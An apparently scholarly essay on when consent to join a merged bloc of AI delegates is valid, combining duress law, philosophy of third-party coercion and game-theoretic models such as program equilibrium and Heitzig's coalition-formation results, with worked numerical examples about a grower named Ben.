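According to Kiener and Patterson, American courts use a three-part test for duress. The other side must have made a threat or done something, that threat or act must have been wrongful, and it must have left the victim no reasonable alternative. Hardship alone isn't enough. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), the claimant wanted to undo the sale of a Picasso by a Jewish couple who had needed the money to escape from fascist Italy. The court accepted that they had sold under great pressure, but held that this wasn't duress because the other side hadn't caused it.

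The main difficulty is deciding which threats are wrongful. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential 1981 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, lists threats of crime and bad-faith threats to break a contract as wrongful. It also includes a threat that leads to an unfair exchange if carrying it out would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person making it. A threat to boycott Ben unless he joins the bloc at a low weight could fit that description. The bloc's ordinary preference for dealing with its own members probably wouldn't, because the members benefit from it.

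A contract made under duress stands unless the injured party chooses to set it aside, according to Clark's *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*. The textbook chapter *Duress* quotes an Australian judge who reasoned that a person under duress knows what he is doing but chooses to submit. Only the victim can use the defence, according to the legal treatise *Duress Does Not Exclude Capacity To Contract*, so a bloc that regretted admitting Ben couldn't get rid of him by pleading that it had coerced him.

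Kiener and Patterson explain this pattern by the conduct of the side that applies the pressure. On their view, a party that breaks the norms for obtaining consent loses its claim to contractual rights. A bloc that bullied Ben therefore couldn't hold him to the agreement, though he could hold the bloc to it.

The right to undo a merger may do little for one person acting alone. If everyone in case A has joined and one member cancels, her income drops to $10,400 a year because the other 99 are still in the bloc. People would be better off leaving only if at least 75 of them left together. A court that cancelled only her contract would give back her delegate, but it would be of little use while the others stayed in the bloc.

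### When somebody else makes the threat

Suppose Ben's bank stays outside the bloc but earns a fee for every person it recruits. The bank threatens to break his loan agreement unless he joins the bloc. The threat is wrongful, but the bloc didn't make it.

In one of Millum's simpler cases, a criminal threatens to beat up a woman unless she gives $500 to a man who knows nothing about the threat. If she escapes and asks for the money back while the man still has it, he should return it, which suggests that her consent was invalid from the start even though he did nothing wrong. If he has already spent it, Millum isn't sure who should bear the loss.

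In another case, the criminal will beat the woman unless she sells her bicycle for $100. The buyer knows this, but he needs a bicycle to get to work and can't afford to just give her the money. Millum thinks that her consent is invalid but that the buyer may go ahead, because the two would choose a sale if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. A buyer who could easily spare the $100 shouldn't take the bicycle in return.

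The law gives more weight to what the buyer knew. Under section 175(2) of the Restatement, a victim can undo a contract induced by an outsider's threat, unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave something of value or relied materially on the deal. An innocent buyer who paid for the bicycle can therefore keep it. Older cases on undue influence, a milder kind of improper pressure, make a similar distinction. *By Whom Undue Influence May Be Exerted* describes a person improperly persuaded to transfer a loan to a religious fund. The executor got the money back. But a mortgage that a wife signs under her husband's undue influence stands if the lender paid out money without knowing about that influence.

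If the bloc arranged the bank's threat, Ben can undo the merger, and neither Millum nor Dougherty would count his consent as valid. Clark treats pressure from the other party's agent the same way, so Ben could also argue that the bank's fee makes the bank the bloc's recruiter.

If the bloc only knows of the threat, Ben can still undo the merger under the Restatement. Millum would ask what else the bloc could do. If it could easily stop the bank by refusing to pay the fee, it shouldn't use the threat to gain a member. If it can't stop the bank, it may admit Ben on decent terms but shouldn't exploit his trouble to push his weight down towards a third.

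Dougherty would count Ben's consent as valid in some of these cases. He imagines a bully who will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She asks the bystander to do it, and Dougherty thinks he has her valid consent, because she really wants him to do it given a threat that he can't stop. If the bank will break the loan agreement unless the bloc admits Ben, he may sincerely want the bloc to admit him. But if the bank only requires him to apply, he will hope to be rejected, and the bloc wouldn't have his valid consent.

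If the bloc profits without knowing of the threat, whether Ben can withdraw under the Restatement depends on what the bloc has done since he signed. If he signed yesterday and the bloc hasn't yet acted on his agreement, he can withdraw. If it has bought land and planted trees in reliance on his agreement, he probably can't. The law then protects the bloc at Ben's expense, though both are innocent, and he would have to seek compensation from the bank. On Millum's view, Ben's consent is still invalid, but the bloc hasn't wronged him by acting on it.

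A merged agent will often have trouble claiming ignorance, because it has all its members' information. If the bank merged before Ben signed, the bloc's agent would have the record of the threat, and the bank would no longer be a third party.

Even so, an agreement isn't always suspect when one side knows that a third party is threatening the other. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) discusses a man who hires a bodyguard because a criminal is threatening him. The man's consent to pay is valid. If Ben joins a growers' bloc for protection against the bloc that is boycotting him, its members are in much the same position as the bodyguard. The boycotters wanted him in their own bloc, and he escapes them by joining the growers.

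Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, offers a more general test for cases where one person's threat makes someone consent to another person's action. The consent is valid as long as the person consenting can choose among all the options that the recipient of her consent owes her, and the recipient isn't offering any autonomy-reducing option that he has a duty to withhold. If the growers' bloc owes Ben nothing beyond honest dealing, it passes this test. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that such consent is only partly valid, disagreeing with philosophers who think it can be fully valid.

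Someone can also threaten Ben through a third party who would rather not be involved. Basu describes a landlord who threatens to stop trading with the village merchant if the merchant deals with a labourer who has refused the landlord's job. Suppose buying from the merchant is worth 10 to the labourer, and the job costs him 9 more than it pays. He would normally turn the job down, but now refusing leaves him with nothing and accepting leaves him with 1. He accepts, and ends up 9 worse off than if the landlord had made no threat.

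The landlord and the merchant each have a right to trade with whomever they like, but Basu argues that the landlord still coerces the labourer if we think the labourer has a right to what he gained from dealing with the merchant. This directly challenges Nozick's view that a choice is voluntary if everyone else acted within their rights. A bloc that stops trading with anyone who buys Ben's apples would be treating Ben as the landlord treats the labourer.

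### Harm to people who sign nothing

Nobody made a threat in case A, so each person who joined probably gave valid permission on Dougherty's account and made a binding contract under American law. Economists often hold that a government shouldn't stop a contract that adults sign voluntarily and that harms nobody else. Basu argues that every contract of a certain type can meet this condition even though the contracts together do harm, and his argument still applies to cases like A.

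His first proof uses an infinite population. Everyone is worse off if infinitely many people sign than if only finitely many do, so no single signature affects anyone else. The odd-numbered people like the contract and sign it, which leaves the even-numbered people worse off even though they never sign.

Since real populations are finite, Basu gives a second version based on differences too small to notice. Most people can't taste one more grain of sugar in their coffee, but they can taste a few hundred. Suppose three people each want to sign a contract, and each notices a loss when both of the others sign but not when only one does. All three sign, and all three may end up worse off than if nobody had. If the government bans the contract but allows an exception whenever signing benefits the signer and nobody else notices a loss, it will grant all three exceptions and produce the outcome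 the ban was meant to prevent. Basu's own example is a job contract that lets the employer sexually harass the worker.

If case A's losses were spread over a merger of a million people, each new member would cost each outsider about 4 cents a year. Nobody would notice one person joining, but once everybody else had joined, the last outsider would have lost about $40,000 a year.

Basu's argument isn't really needed for money losses, though, because they can be added together. The first person to join takes 4 cents from each of 999,999 others, which is also about $40,000. That merger harms other people, so a principle that protects only harmless contracts doesn't protect it. The argument is more useful for losses that are hard to count, such as the gradual neglect of courts that the bloc's members no longer need.

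Basu's argument doesn't count against Ben's consent, because it assumes that the contracts are voluntary and objects to their combined effects. A government could limit the size of blocs without claiming that any member's consent was invalid, just as it can limit the catch in a fishery without claiming that anyone fished unwillingly. The members would still have given permission, and perhaps taken on obligations, but their consent doesn't resolve the complaint of someone who never signed and now has to live with the bloc's power.

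Whether a person's consent to a contract is valid may depend partly on the effects of allowing contracts of that kind. Wertheimer accepts that an employer who offers a job in return for sex violates the applicant's rights, partly because of what would happen to applicants in general if employers could make such offers. If these offers are banned, employers still need staff, so they make better ones. In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier argues that Wertheimer should apply this reasoning more widely, since deals that exploit people's bad circumstances can entrench those circumstances. The reasoning wouldn't apply to a patient with gangrene, because forbidding surgeons to offer amputation wouldn't lead to a better offer.

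If the bloc needs Ben's apples, a ban on "merge or we won't trade" would make it trade with him on ordinary terms. He therefore has a case for a right against that offer, and his consent to it would be invalid. If the bloc can do without him, a ban on its invitation would leave him with a $20,000 orchard instead of a $30,800 one. Gauthier's reasoning therefore gives the strongest protection to holdouts whom the bloc needs, who already had the most bargaining power.

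## Do AI delegates strengthen the pressure or relieve it?

In the examples so far, people read the offers themselves, guessed what their neighbours would do, and signed or refused. If AI delegates do this for them, the payoffs stay the same, but the decisions come much faster and the same software may make many of them. That mostly hurts people who would rather not merge. But delegates can also make promises that other delegates can check, which could help those people refuse together.

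### A run that finishes overnight

In case A of the 100-person example, people are better off joining than refusing once more than 40 others have joined. Suppose every delegate checks the membership once a minute, and its principal has told it to choose whichever option leaves the principal better off. If the 41st person joins at two o'clock one night, the other 59 delegates all join within a minute, and everybody wakes up in a bloc that nobody wanted.

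If people had signed up by hand, the run might have taken weeks, giving them time to talk to each other. But talking would have helped only until 26 people had joined, because after that the rest would have had no reason to organise a refusal. Fast delegates can end that early period before anybody notices it.

A delegate could ask its principal before doing anything as serious as merging. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of designs from the research organisation Forethought, describes delegates that negotiate through a neutral mediator and bring a proposal back to their principals. They also check in along the way if a matter is important enough and they aren't confident what the principal would want. A merger is important enough, but a minute after two a delegate can be quite confident, because almost anybody would rather have $39,900 than $10,400. It would have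 been worth waking its principal earlier to ask whether to get her neighbours to refuse, but joining still looked like a bad deal then and the delegate had nothing to report.

Suppose she has told her delegate never to merge without asking her, and she wakes up to find that she is the only person outside the bloc. Her instruction keeps her from joining without knowing it, but her slow delegate can't stop the 99 faster ones from forming the bloc.

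Shared software adds the risk that delegates all make the same mistake. Suppose each delegate has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a rumour as proof that the bloc will pass 40 members, and joins if it makes that mistake. If the delegates err independently, about ten join and there is almost no chance that more than 40 do, so the run almost certainly never starts. If they all run on the same model and misread the rumour in the same way, there is a one-in-ten chance that they all join, and otherwise none do. Real delegates' mistakes would be only partly correlated, since each also works from what it knows about its own principal.

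### "I refuse if you refuse"

Delegates that run on the same software can also recognise each other, which gives people a way to refuse together. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his version of a game, each player submits a program that chooses an action for them, and every program can first read the text of the others.

Suppose an organiser approaches Ben and another grower, Gita, and offers a bonus to anyone who joins alone. The table shows what each would get, in thousands of dollars.

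| | Gita refuses | Gita joins |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben refuses** | Ben 36, Gita 36 | Ben 20, Gita 40 |
| **Ben joins** | Ben 40, Gita 20 | Ben 30, Gita 30 |

Whatever Gita does, Ben gets more by joining, and the same is true of her. So both join and get 30, although they would have had 36 if both had refused. An ordinary promise to refuse doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose both give their delegates the same program, which refuses if the other delegate's program is identical and joins otherwise. Both delegates refuse, so Ben and Gita each keep 36. If Gita switches to a program that always joins, Ben's delegate joins too, and she gets 30. If she switches to one that always refuses, Ben's delegate still joins, and she gets 20. Neither can gain by being the only one to change programs. Ben also takes no risk by using this program, since it never leaves him refusing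 alone.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any average outcome the players can produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves. Here, each can guarantee 30 by joining. So the programs could also enforce a deal in which Gita's delegate always refuses and Ben's joins a quarter of the time, which gives Ben 37 on average and Gita 32. If she tried to get out of it, his delegate would always join and she would get at most 30. The programs can enforce a deal, but Ben and Gita still have to bargain over which one.

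The same method can stop the run in case A. Each person's delegate could publish a commitment to refuse that takes effect only when 61 people have signed it. Nobody is bound before then, so nobody loses anything by signing. Once it takes effect, at most 39 people can join. Refusing is then worth at least $34,400 to each signer, compared with $33,900 for joining, so none of them would want to break the commitment. The other 39 can see that the bloc will never reach its tipping point, so they have no reason to join either.

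An organiser could still pay those 39 people to join, but it would have to pay almost as much as it paid the first 40 in the original example, about $410,000 a year. It would also end up with a much smaller bloc and nobody to charge an entry fee. In Genicot and Ray's model, a proposer always wins in the end because people can't bind one another, but the contract among the other 61 lets them do so. People could sign such a contract without AI, but someone would have to find 61 willing people and collect their signatures before the run started.

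Conditional commitments can also start a bloc that everyone wants. In case B, nobody wants to go first, but each person could promise to join if all the others do. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) models a similar process, in which an AI mediator proposes that two groups merge around a compromise text and the members vote. The model doesn't include members who approve only if they expect enough others to join, though the paper mentions this as a natural extension.

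A bloc can use the same tool against a holdout. Ben might normally suspect a threatened boycott is a bluff. But if the merged agent publishes a program that will stop all trade with him on Friday unless he joins, and his delegate can confirm that nobody can change it, he has no reason to doubt the threat. Much then depends on who commits first. If 61 people have already committed to refuse, the bloc may never get big enough to threaten anyone.

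All of this requires that delegates can check each other's commitments, which is still hard. Reading a program helps little if the other side is running a different one. Forethought suggests investigating whether it is feasible to show what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties, and considers the security that high-stakes automated negotiation needs impossible today. Language models make the problem harder, because two delegates with different private instructions will never be identical, and neither can tell exactly what the other will do by reading it. A delegate could instead hand this one decision to a short, separate program that everyone can read, but the others would also need to verify that the delegate can't override it.

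### Agreements inside agreements

Delegates could also keep negotiating after a merger, forming blocs, breaking them up and forming new ones. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, asks whether such a process always ends with a "grand coalition", one agreement that covers everybody. His main example is countries that link their carbon markets.

In Heitzig's model, an agreement can contain earlier ones. Two countries might link their markets first and then, as a pair, link with a third. Everyone covered by a new agreement must approve it. Ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement that contains it, because one of the parties to the larger agreement no longer exists. Heitzig considers two termination rules. Unanimous termination requires approval from everyone in the largest agreement that would end, while unilateral termination lets any member of an agreement end it.

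The model assumes that the total payoff is highest when one agreement covers everybody. The members of each new agreement divide the gain from it, each getting a positive share. They look ahead and sign only if they expect to do at least as well as they would by negotiating further. They also don't sign if a group of them has an alternative that everyone in the group would prefer. Heitzig describes a procedure that leads to this behaviour, in which someone proposes a change, anyone can suggest an amendment, and those who must approve the change vote on it.

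He proves that if the process ever reaches an agreement covering everybody, nobody will end it, under either termination rule and however patient the members are. Under unilateral termination, a member could cancel the global agreement alone, but this would only restore the situation that every member had just agreed to leave. A member could also bring down the global agreement by cancelling a smaller one inside it, but that was already possible one step earlier, and anyone who preferred the result would have done it then instead of signing. Under unanimous termination, everybody would have to gain from ending the agreement, which is impossible because their total payoff is already at its highest.

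In this model, a bloc that nobody leaves can contain members who are much worse off than when the process began. The lack of departures doesn't show that everybody likes the bloc, so it offers only limited reassurance to people who worry about blocs.

### Better off at every step

One of Heitzig's examples shows how this can happen with four people, A, B, C and D. The table lists what each gets per period under different agreements.

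| Agreements | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 112 | 128 |
| A and B merge | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B merge, then all four | 124 | 124 | 4 | 4 |
| All four merge at once | 4 | 4 | 116 | 132 |
| A and B merge, then C and D | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

A merger of all four raises the total from 240 to 256, and they split the gain of 16 equally. If they all merge at the start, C goes from 112 to 116. But if A and B merge first, C drops to 0, and joining the other three then takes her from 0 to 4. The final bloc and her share of the gain are the same either way, but she ends up with 4 instead of 116 because the model measures the gain against the situation just before the merger.

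A and B didn't need C's approval to merge with each other. If she signs the last agreement, everybody has approved every step they took part in and gained from it, but C has still lost 108. Cancelling the last agreement wouldn't get her 112 back, because A and B would still have their agreement and she isn't a party to it. Ben is in the same position when he gains by joining a bloc that has already shrunk his orchard.

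C doesn't have to accept the 4, though. In a solution that Heitzig computed for this example, she and D refuse because they can merge with each other and get 120 each. That solution uses definitions he has since replaced, but C might still refuse because of those payoffs. She is in a better position than Ben because D is still outside and would gain as much as she would from a second bloc. If D had already joined A and B, she would have had nobody left to merge with.

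The agents in Briman and colleagues' simplest version instead approve a text only if they like it better than the original status quo, which stays the same however many groups have merged since. C would therefore vote against the last agreement, since 4 is less than 112. She would be right that the whole process had made her worse off, but her vote would leave her with 0 if A and B stayed merged and D wouldn't join her.

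### Why refusing gets cheaper

It is harder to settle whether everybody always ends up in one global agreement. Heitzig proves that the process either stops there or goes on forming and ending smaller agreements forever. If members can end agreements unilaterally, the proof also needs a technical condition about ties. The endless cycle can't happen with three people. It also can't happen if people care little enough about the future and every agreement benefits its members as a group, or if everyone prefers any global agreement to any partial one and nobody would end a global agreement once it existed.

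In the solution Heitzig computed for the four-person example, the process cycles. A and B merge, C and D merge, A and B split up, and then C and D split up, which returns everyone to the start. Whenever all four could merge, someone prefers to continue the cycle. Under his current definitions, no cycle can repeat on a fixed schedule like this, because someone eventually reaches a situation they would rather stay in than leave. He doesn't know whether a cycle with random steps is possible. When he tried several hundred sets of numbers in each of two standard economic models, every solution he found ended with everyone in one agreement.

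The question is most open when people are patient and negotiate quickly, and he expects automated negotiators to bring us closer to those conditions. Suppose a last merger would make a group better off by $36,500 a year. If the members meet once a year, one refusal costs the group $36,500. If they meet once a day, it costs $100, and if their delegates meet once a minute, it costs about 7 cents. When meetings are that frequent, someone who thinks her share is too small can refuse and ask for more, with almost no loss to herself or the rest of the group.

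Heitzig puts this in terms of a discount factor,

*δ* = (1 − *β*)*e*^(−*ρ*Δ*t*),

where *ρ* measures impatience, Δ*t* is the length of a round, and *β* is the chance that negotiations collapse in any one round. A round without the global agreement costs the group a fraction 1 − *δ* of what it would gain from having one. Shorter rounds raise *δ*, but only up to 1 − *β*. If each refusal carries a 5 per cent risk that the talks end for good, faster delegates can't make refusing cheaper than that. An organiser who wants quick agreement can therefore keep the pressure up by making offers that expire.

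Refusing can even be profitable. In one of Heitzig's calculations, four firms could form a cartel. The least efficient firm earns 2.28 per period when nobody cooperates and would earn 4.31 if all four joined at once. If it lets the other three merge first, it earns 4.33 on its own, and then 4.97 when it joins them. Like the outsider in Cournot's model, it benefits from the others' merger, so it has a better starting point when it joins. Being able to refuse with little loss lets C wait, but it doesn't improve her starting point, which got worse when the others merged.

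In the cartel example, the global agreement is "efficient" in the sense that it maximises the four firms' total profit. Their customers aren't players, so the model leaves out what they lose from higher prices. A bloc of all the growers, packers and fruit buyers in Ben's valley could be efficient in the same sense and still act as a cartel, raising prices for everyone who eats apples.

Two other assumptions make the model more favorable to holdouts than a real merger might be. First, people can make side payments of any size, so the group can always divide its gain in a way that benefits every signatory. Ben's bloc might be unable to do this if he objects to losing his own delegate, which money may not replace. Second, Heitzig leaves out individual withdrawal, in which one member leaves and the rest stay merged. Under unilateral termination, a member who wants to leave ends the agreement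 for everyone, which is a powerful threat. A member of a merged agent would more likely leave alone, and the bloc would continue without her.

Heitzig also tried dividing the long-term gain from each agreement instead of the gain per period. If every agreement benefits its members as a group in the long run, *n* people then all end up in one agreement after at most *n* − 1 mergers. But the members still measure that gain against what they could expect with only the existing agreements, so dividing it wouldn't give C back what she lost when A and B merged.

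### When the agents make mistakes

These proofs assume that people, or their delegates, never make mistakes. When Heitzig let the four firms choose with some randomness, the cartel took much longer to form, and firms sometimes broke it up. At one fairly high level of randomness, it took an expected 854 rounds to form. In a simulated run of 1,200 rounds, the firms ended their first four-way agreement after eleven rounds, but a later one held until the end of the run. Under unanimous termination, breakups became exponentially rarer as he reduced the randomness.

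Language models do make such mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 trials in which agents based on GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 sorted themselves into teams. Each agent had scores for skills such as mathematics and factual knowledge. A team's value rose with its best score in each skill and fell with its size, to reflect the difficulty of coordination. The researchers counted a grouping as stable if no agent would rather switch teams.

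With standard prompts, the agents reached a stable grouping 41.8 per cent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent, and a prompt that guided them through comparing possible teams raised it to 73.2 per cent. These differences suggest that a company that writes the standard instructions for millions of delegates could influence which blocs last. All three models are now old, and newer ones may depend less on the wording of the prompt.

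A stable grouping can still be a bad one. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 reliably picked the better of two teams only when their values per member differed by more than about 0.15, and Llama-3 only when the difference exceeded about 0.22. The gaps between teams could be as small as 0.08. They conclude that stability depends mainly on whether an agent gives the same answer each time, even if that answer is wrong. A delegate that consistently misjudged its principal's interests could therefore help hold together a bloc that was bad for her.

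The experiment provides little evidence about holdouts because its design rules out the pressure on them. An agent's payoff depends only on who is in its own team, so an agent working alone gets the same payoff whether or not others merge. In Guo and colleagues' example, two of three agents get 0.10 each as a pair, and all three together get 0.02 each. By the same formula, each would get at least 0.30 by working alone, so none of them has a reason to join a team. The agents also weren't acting for anybody, so there was no person whose consent could be in question.

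### What people do when they have a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with human principals. It put 243 people in groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games of nine turns, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on the move the player had drafted. A delegate chose and made the move, and the player couldn't veto it. All three ran on the same model, and players decided every turn whether to use the help.

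When participants were asked which they would want if they played again, 44 per cent chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted no AI. Yet groups with access to delegates did best. They achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the possible gains from trade than people in an earlier study without AI, who achieved 53.7 per cent. The adviser and the coach made little difference. The improvement with delegates is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

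The researchers think players' own decisions limited the benefit of the AI's better offers. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed its suggestion 29 per cent of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. Only about 31 per cent of players who got the coach's comments on an offer changed it. Speed may also have mattered. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took over ten seconds on average to respond, which the researchers think pushed people into quick moves of their own.

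People who didn't use the delegate weren't left behind. In games where delegates were available, players who never used one to make an offer scored 0.218 on average, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for players in the earlier study without AI. The researchers suggest that the delegates' better offers improved the market for everyone. But they warn that better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand, and the difference from the earlier study wasn't statistically significant after correction.

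Even if the finding holds up, it doesn't show that holdouts from a bloc would do well. Each delegate worked for one player, and nobody merged. A player who refused every trade kept their chips, which held their value to that player, so the others could deny them a good trade but couldn't make them poorer. The game is therefore closer to Krier's world of easy bargaining between separate delegates than to case A, where outsiders get poorer with each new member.

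The players' preferences are better evidence because they concern control as well as money. About four in five preferred the adviser, the coach or no AI, all of which left the final decision to them, even though players who used the delegate could take back control on the next turn. A member of a merged bloc may never be able to do that. The stakes were small, with an average bonus of $4.50, and people might feel differently if a delegate had proved it could earn them thousands. But if these preferences carry over to mergers, many people would join a bloc for Dana's reason, because refusing had become unacceptable, and would still rather have kept a delegate of their own.

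## What terms would make a refusal a real option?

Some people would join a bloc only because they couldn't afford to keep a delegate of their own. In the 100-person example, each person has $50,000 a year if nobody merges. Once the other 99 have joined, a refuser has $10,400, and joining would give her $39,900 in case A and $79,500 in case B. A law or the bloc's charter could change what refusers get, or how many people must sign before a merger takes effect. How far those changes should go depends partly on what a bloc owes the people outside it.

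### What a bloc owes outsiders

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that any number of people may form a government without asking anyone else, because the rest "are left as they were in the liberty of the state of nature". By the same reasoning, if Ben's neighbours merge and he keeps his $36,000 orchard, they don't need to ask him. Locke's reason is harder to apply if the merger cuts the orchard's value to $20,000. Locke was writing about freedom, and nobody has ordered Ben to obey the bloc, so on a narrow reading he is still as he was. On a wider reading, people may unite without consulting outsiders because their agreement does outsiders no harm, so the argument would not cover a merger that cost Ben nearly half the value of his orchard.

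Nozick thought that people who restrain outsiders have to compensate them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a society without a government, where most people hire the same protection agency and a few independents enforce their own rights. The agency may stop the independents from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. But then an independent can't credibly threaten a client who robs him, so the clients owe him compensation. Nozick expects that the least expensive way to compensate him is to protect him against the agency's clients.

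He takes the principle from the case of an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. They gain safety and the epileptic loses something that nearly everyone does and needs, so they must compensate him. They owe him only the amount by which taxis cost him more than a car would have. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, since that isn't a normal part of anyone's life.

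A bloc could end up in the agency's position if it ran the valley's online market and barred unmerged delegates because it couldn't check what they would do. Its members would then owe Ben compensation, and the cheapest form might be a delegate that works only for him and meets their standards. If that delegate costs $1,000 a year and he used to pay $600 for his own, they owe him $400. If he used to do his own haggling for nothing and has no money to spare, they owe him the whole $1,000. But Nozick's principle applies only when somebody forbids something, so a bloc that simply prefers to deal with its own members owes Ben nothing under this principle.

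Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to derive morality from bargaining among self-interested people, which required a fair starting point. His "proviso" rules out bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. Whether this protects Ben depends largely on what counts as worsening. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains that Gauthier compares your situation with what you could have expected if I weren't there. The proviso also allows some harm. If I live upstream and dump waste in the river, I make you worse off, but I don't benefit from your loss, because I would be just as well off if you didn't exist.

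By this test, the nursery doesn't worsen Ben's situation when it stops selling to him, since without the nursery he would have had no saplings from it. It only fails to better his situation, and Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, stresses that the proviso doesn't forbid that. Even the boycott seems to pass. The closure fails, at least if the bloc shut the packing house to bring the growers in, because the packing house would still be open without the bloc, and the bloc gained by taking it away from Ben. A defender of Ben could reply that we should imagine the valley without the merger, not without the nursery. That would give Ben the answer he wants, but it is a different test from Gauthier's.

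Torek thinks the proviso also gives owners less protection than Gauthier hoped. If you farm the best unowned land and I have to work poorer soil, I can take enough of your crop to make up the difference, because I end up no better off than I would have been without you. If the bloc had claimed a spring that nobody owned, Ben could take water on the same grounds, but the argument doesn't entitle him to the customers he lost.

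None of the three principles clearly entitles Ben to his old orchard when his neighbours merely prefer one another. But there is another reason to want better terms, even if nobody owes them to him. We can't tell from his signature whether he wants the bloc unless he could have refused and still had roughly what he had before.

### Testing the rules

The table shows what several rules would do in the 100-person example, in thousands of dollars a year.

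| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Everyone can end up inside, with 39.9 | Everyone can end up inside, with 79.5, or stuck outside, with 50 |
| All 100 must sign | No bloc; everyone has 50 | Everyone has reason to sign and gets 79.5 |
| 60 must sign | A bloc can form; with 60 members, they get 35.9 and refusers 26 | A bloc forms; with 60 members, they get 59.5 and refusers 26 |
| Refusers get 50 | No bloc | Joining pays only after more than 40 others have joined |
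| Refusers get 50, and 60 must sign | No bloc | Everyone has reason to sign; members get at least 59.5 |

If a merger is void unless everyone signs, a refuser always keeps 50, because no bloc forms. In case A, the only change signing can bring is a drop from 50 to 39.9, so nobody has reason to sign. In case B, signing raises an agent's payoff to 79.5 if everyone else signs and changes nothing otherwise.

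A threshold of 60 helps people in case A much less. Someone who expects exactly 59 others to sign should refuse, since her signature would create a bloc in which she gets 35.9. If fewer sign, the merger is void whatever she does. If 60 or more sign, it goes ahead without her and she gets at most 26, so she would rather have signed. Everyone therefore signs if everyone expects the merger to succeed.

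The threshold can make the trap more tempting, because nobody risks being stuck in a tiny bloc. A person who considers every number of other signers equally likely would expect to gain $4,750 a year by joining without a threshold and about $7,800 with one. Raising the threshold to 99 doesn't rule out the trap either, but it makes a joint refusal easier to organise. Only two people are then needed to block the merger, compared with 41 when it needs 60 signatures.

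Guaranteeing every refuser 50 stops the bloc in case A, because even a member of a complete bloc gets only 39.9. In case B, the guarantee alone leaves people waiting for one another, since joining gives a person more than 50 only after more than 40 others have joined. Adding a threshold solves this, because signers are then bound only if enough others sign.

Few people would work this out before signing. Forethought proposes software it calls "charter tech", which would read an organisation's rules, forecast how people would behave under them, look for ways to abuse them and suggest safer versions. Such a tool might have warned the people in case A about the threshold of 60. Forethought adds that someone with better access to the tool than others could use it to find weaknesses to exploit, so the organiser should not be the only one who has it.

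### Who pays for the guarantee

If 60 people join in case B, the other 40 each need $24,000 a year to get back to 50. That comes to $960,000 a year, or $16,000 per member, and paying it would leave the members with less than they had before the merger.

| Members in case B | A refuser's income without the guarantee | A member's income before paying for it | A member's income after paying for it |
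|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 | 59.5 | 43.5 |
| 68 | 22.8 | 63.5 | 50.7 |
| 80 | 18 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| 99 | 10.4 | 79 | 78.6 |

If the members pay, the threshold has to be 68. The guarantee costs little when it works well, since nobody claims it if everybody joins.

The members of a smaller bloc can't afford the guarantee because outsiders lose more from the bloc than the members gain. With 60 members, the 100 people have 4,610 between them, compared with 5,000 before. If taxpayers elsewhere paid for the guarantee, the 60 would still go ahead and keep their 59.5 each. Making the members pay therefore also tests whether the bloc is worth having, and Case A fails that test at every size.

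Nozick suggests a similar test for pollution. Society should allow a polluting activity if those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate those it harms, and the beneficiaries should then pay. He had property damage in mind and would probably not extend the test to lost customers. But he also discusses a practical problem that outsiders to a merger would share. If a polluter costs every American twenty cents, nobody will sue, however large the total. Nozick suggests letting any lawyer sue on behalf of the public, pass the money on to those who claim their part, and keep what nobody claims as income. In a merger of a million people, where each new member costs each outsider about four cents a year, the outsiders' delegates could claim compensation for them.

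In the example everybody knows that a refuser used to have 50, but Ben's income varies with the frost, and he has an incentive to claim that his good years were typical. A guarantee that tops him up to a fixed sum also gives him less reason to prune his trees. And it has to end at some point, since the bloc can hardly owe his descendants the profits of an orchard they never ran. Paying him the average of his last few years' income, for long enough to let him find other buyers, would avoid the worst of these problems, but he could then afford to refuse for only ten years or so.

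### Getting in, getting out and doing business

Other terms cost less than a guarantee. One is to let people join at any time, on the same terms as the first members. This removes the pressure in a two-tier takeover bid, in which shareholders sell early because latecomers get less. It also reduces the loss from waiting. If the other 99 people in case A have joined, a person who takes a month to think it over loses about $2,500, but if she missed a deadline, she might have only $10,400 a year from then on. People who can safely wait have less reason to join because of a rumour.

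But the payoffs in the example already assume equal terms and no deadline, and the bloc in case A can still tip. Open entry helps people who fear that others might join, but once more than 40 have joined, it only lets the rest join too.

A right to leave is also strongest early on. In case A, it would undo a bloc that was still small, but once everyone has joined, a person who leaves alone drops to 10.4, however fairly the bloc pays out her share. Locke thought that someone who merely owned land under a government could sell it and go, but that a person who had expressly agreed to join was bound for good unless the government collapsed or cut him off. A similar rule for blocs would prevent people who had signed under pressure from leaving.

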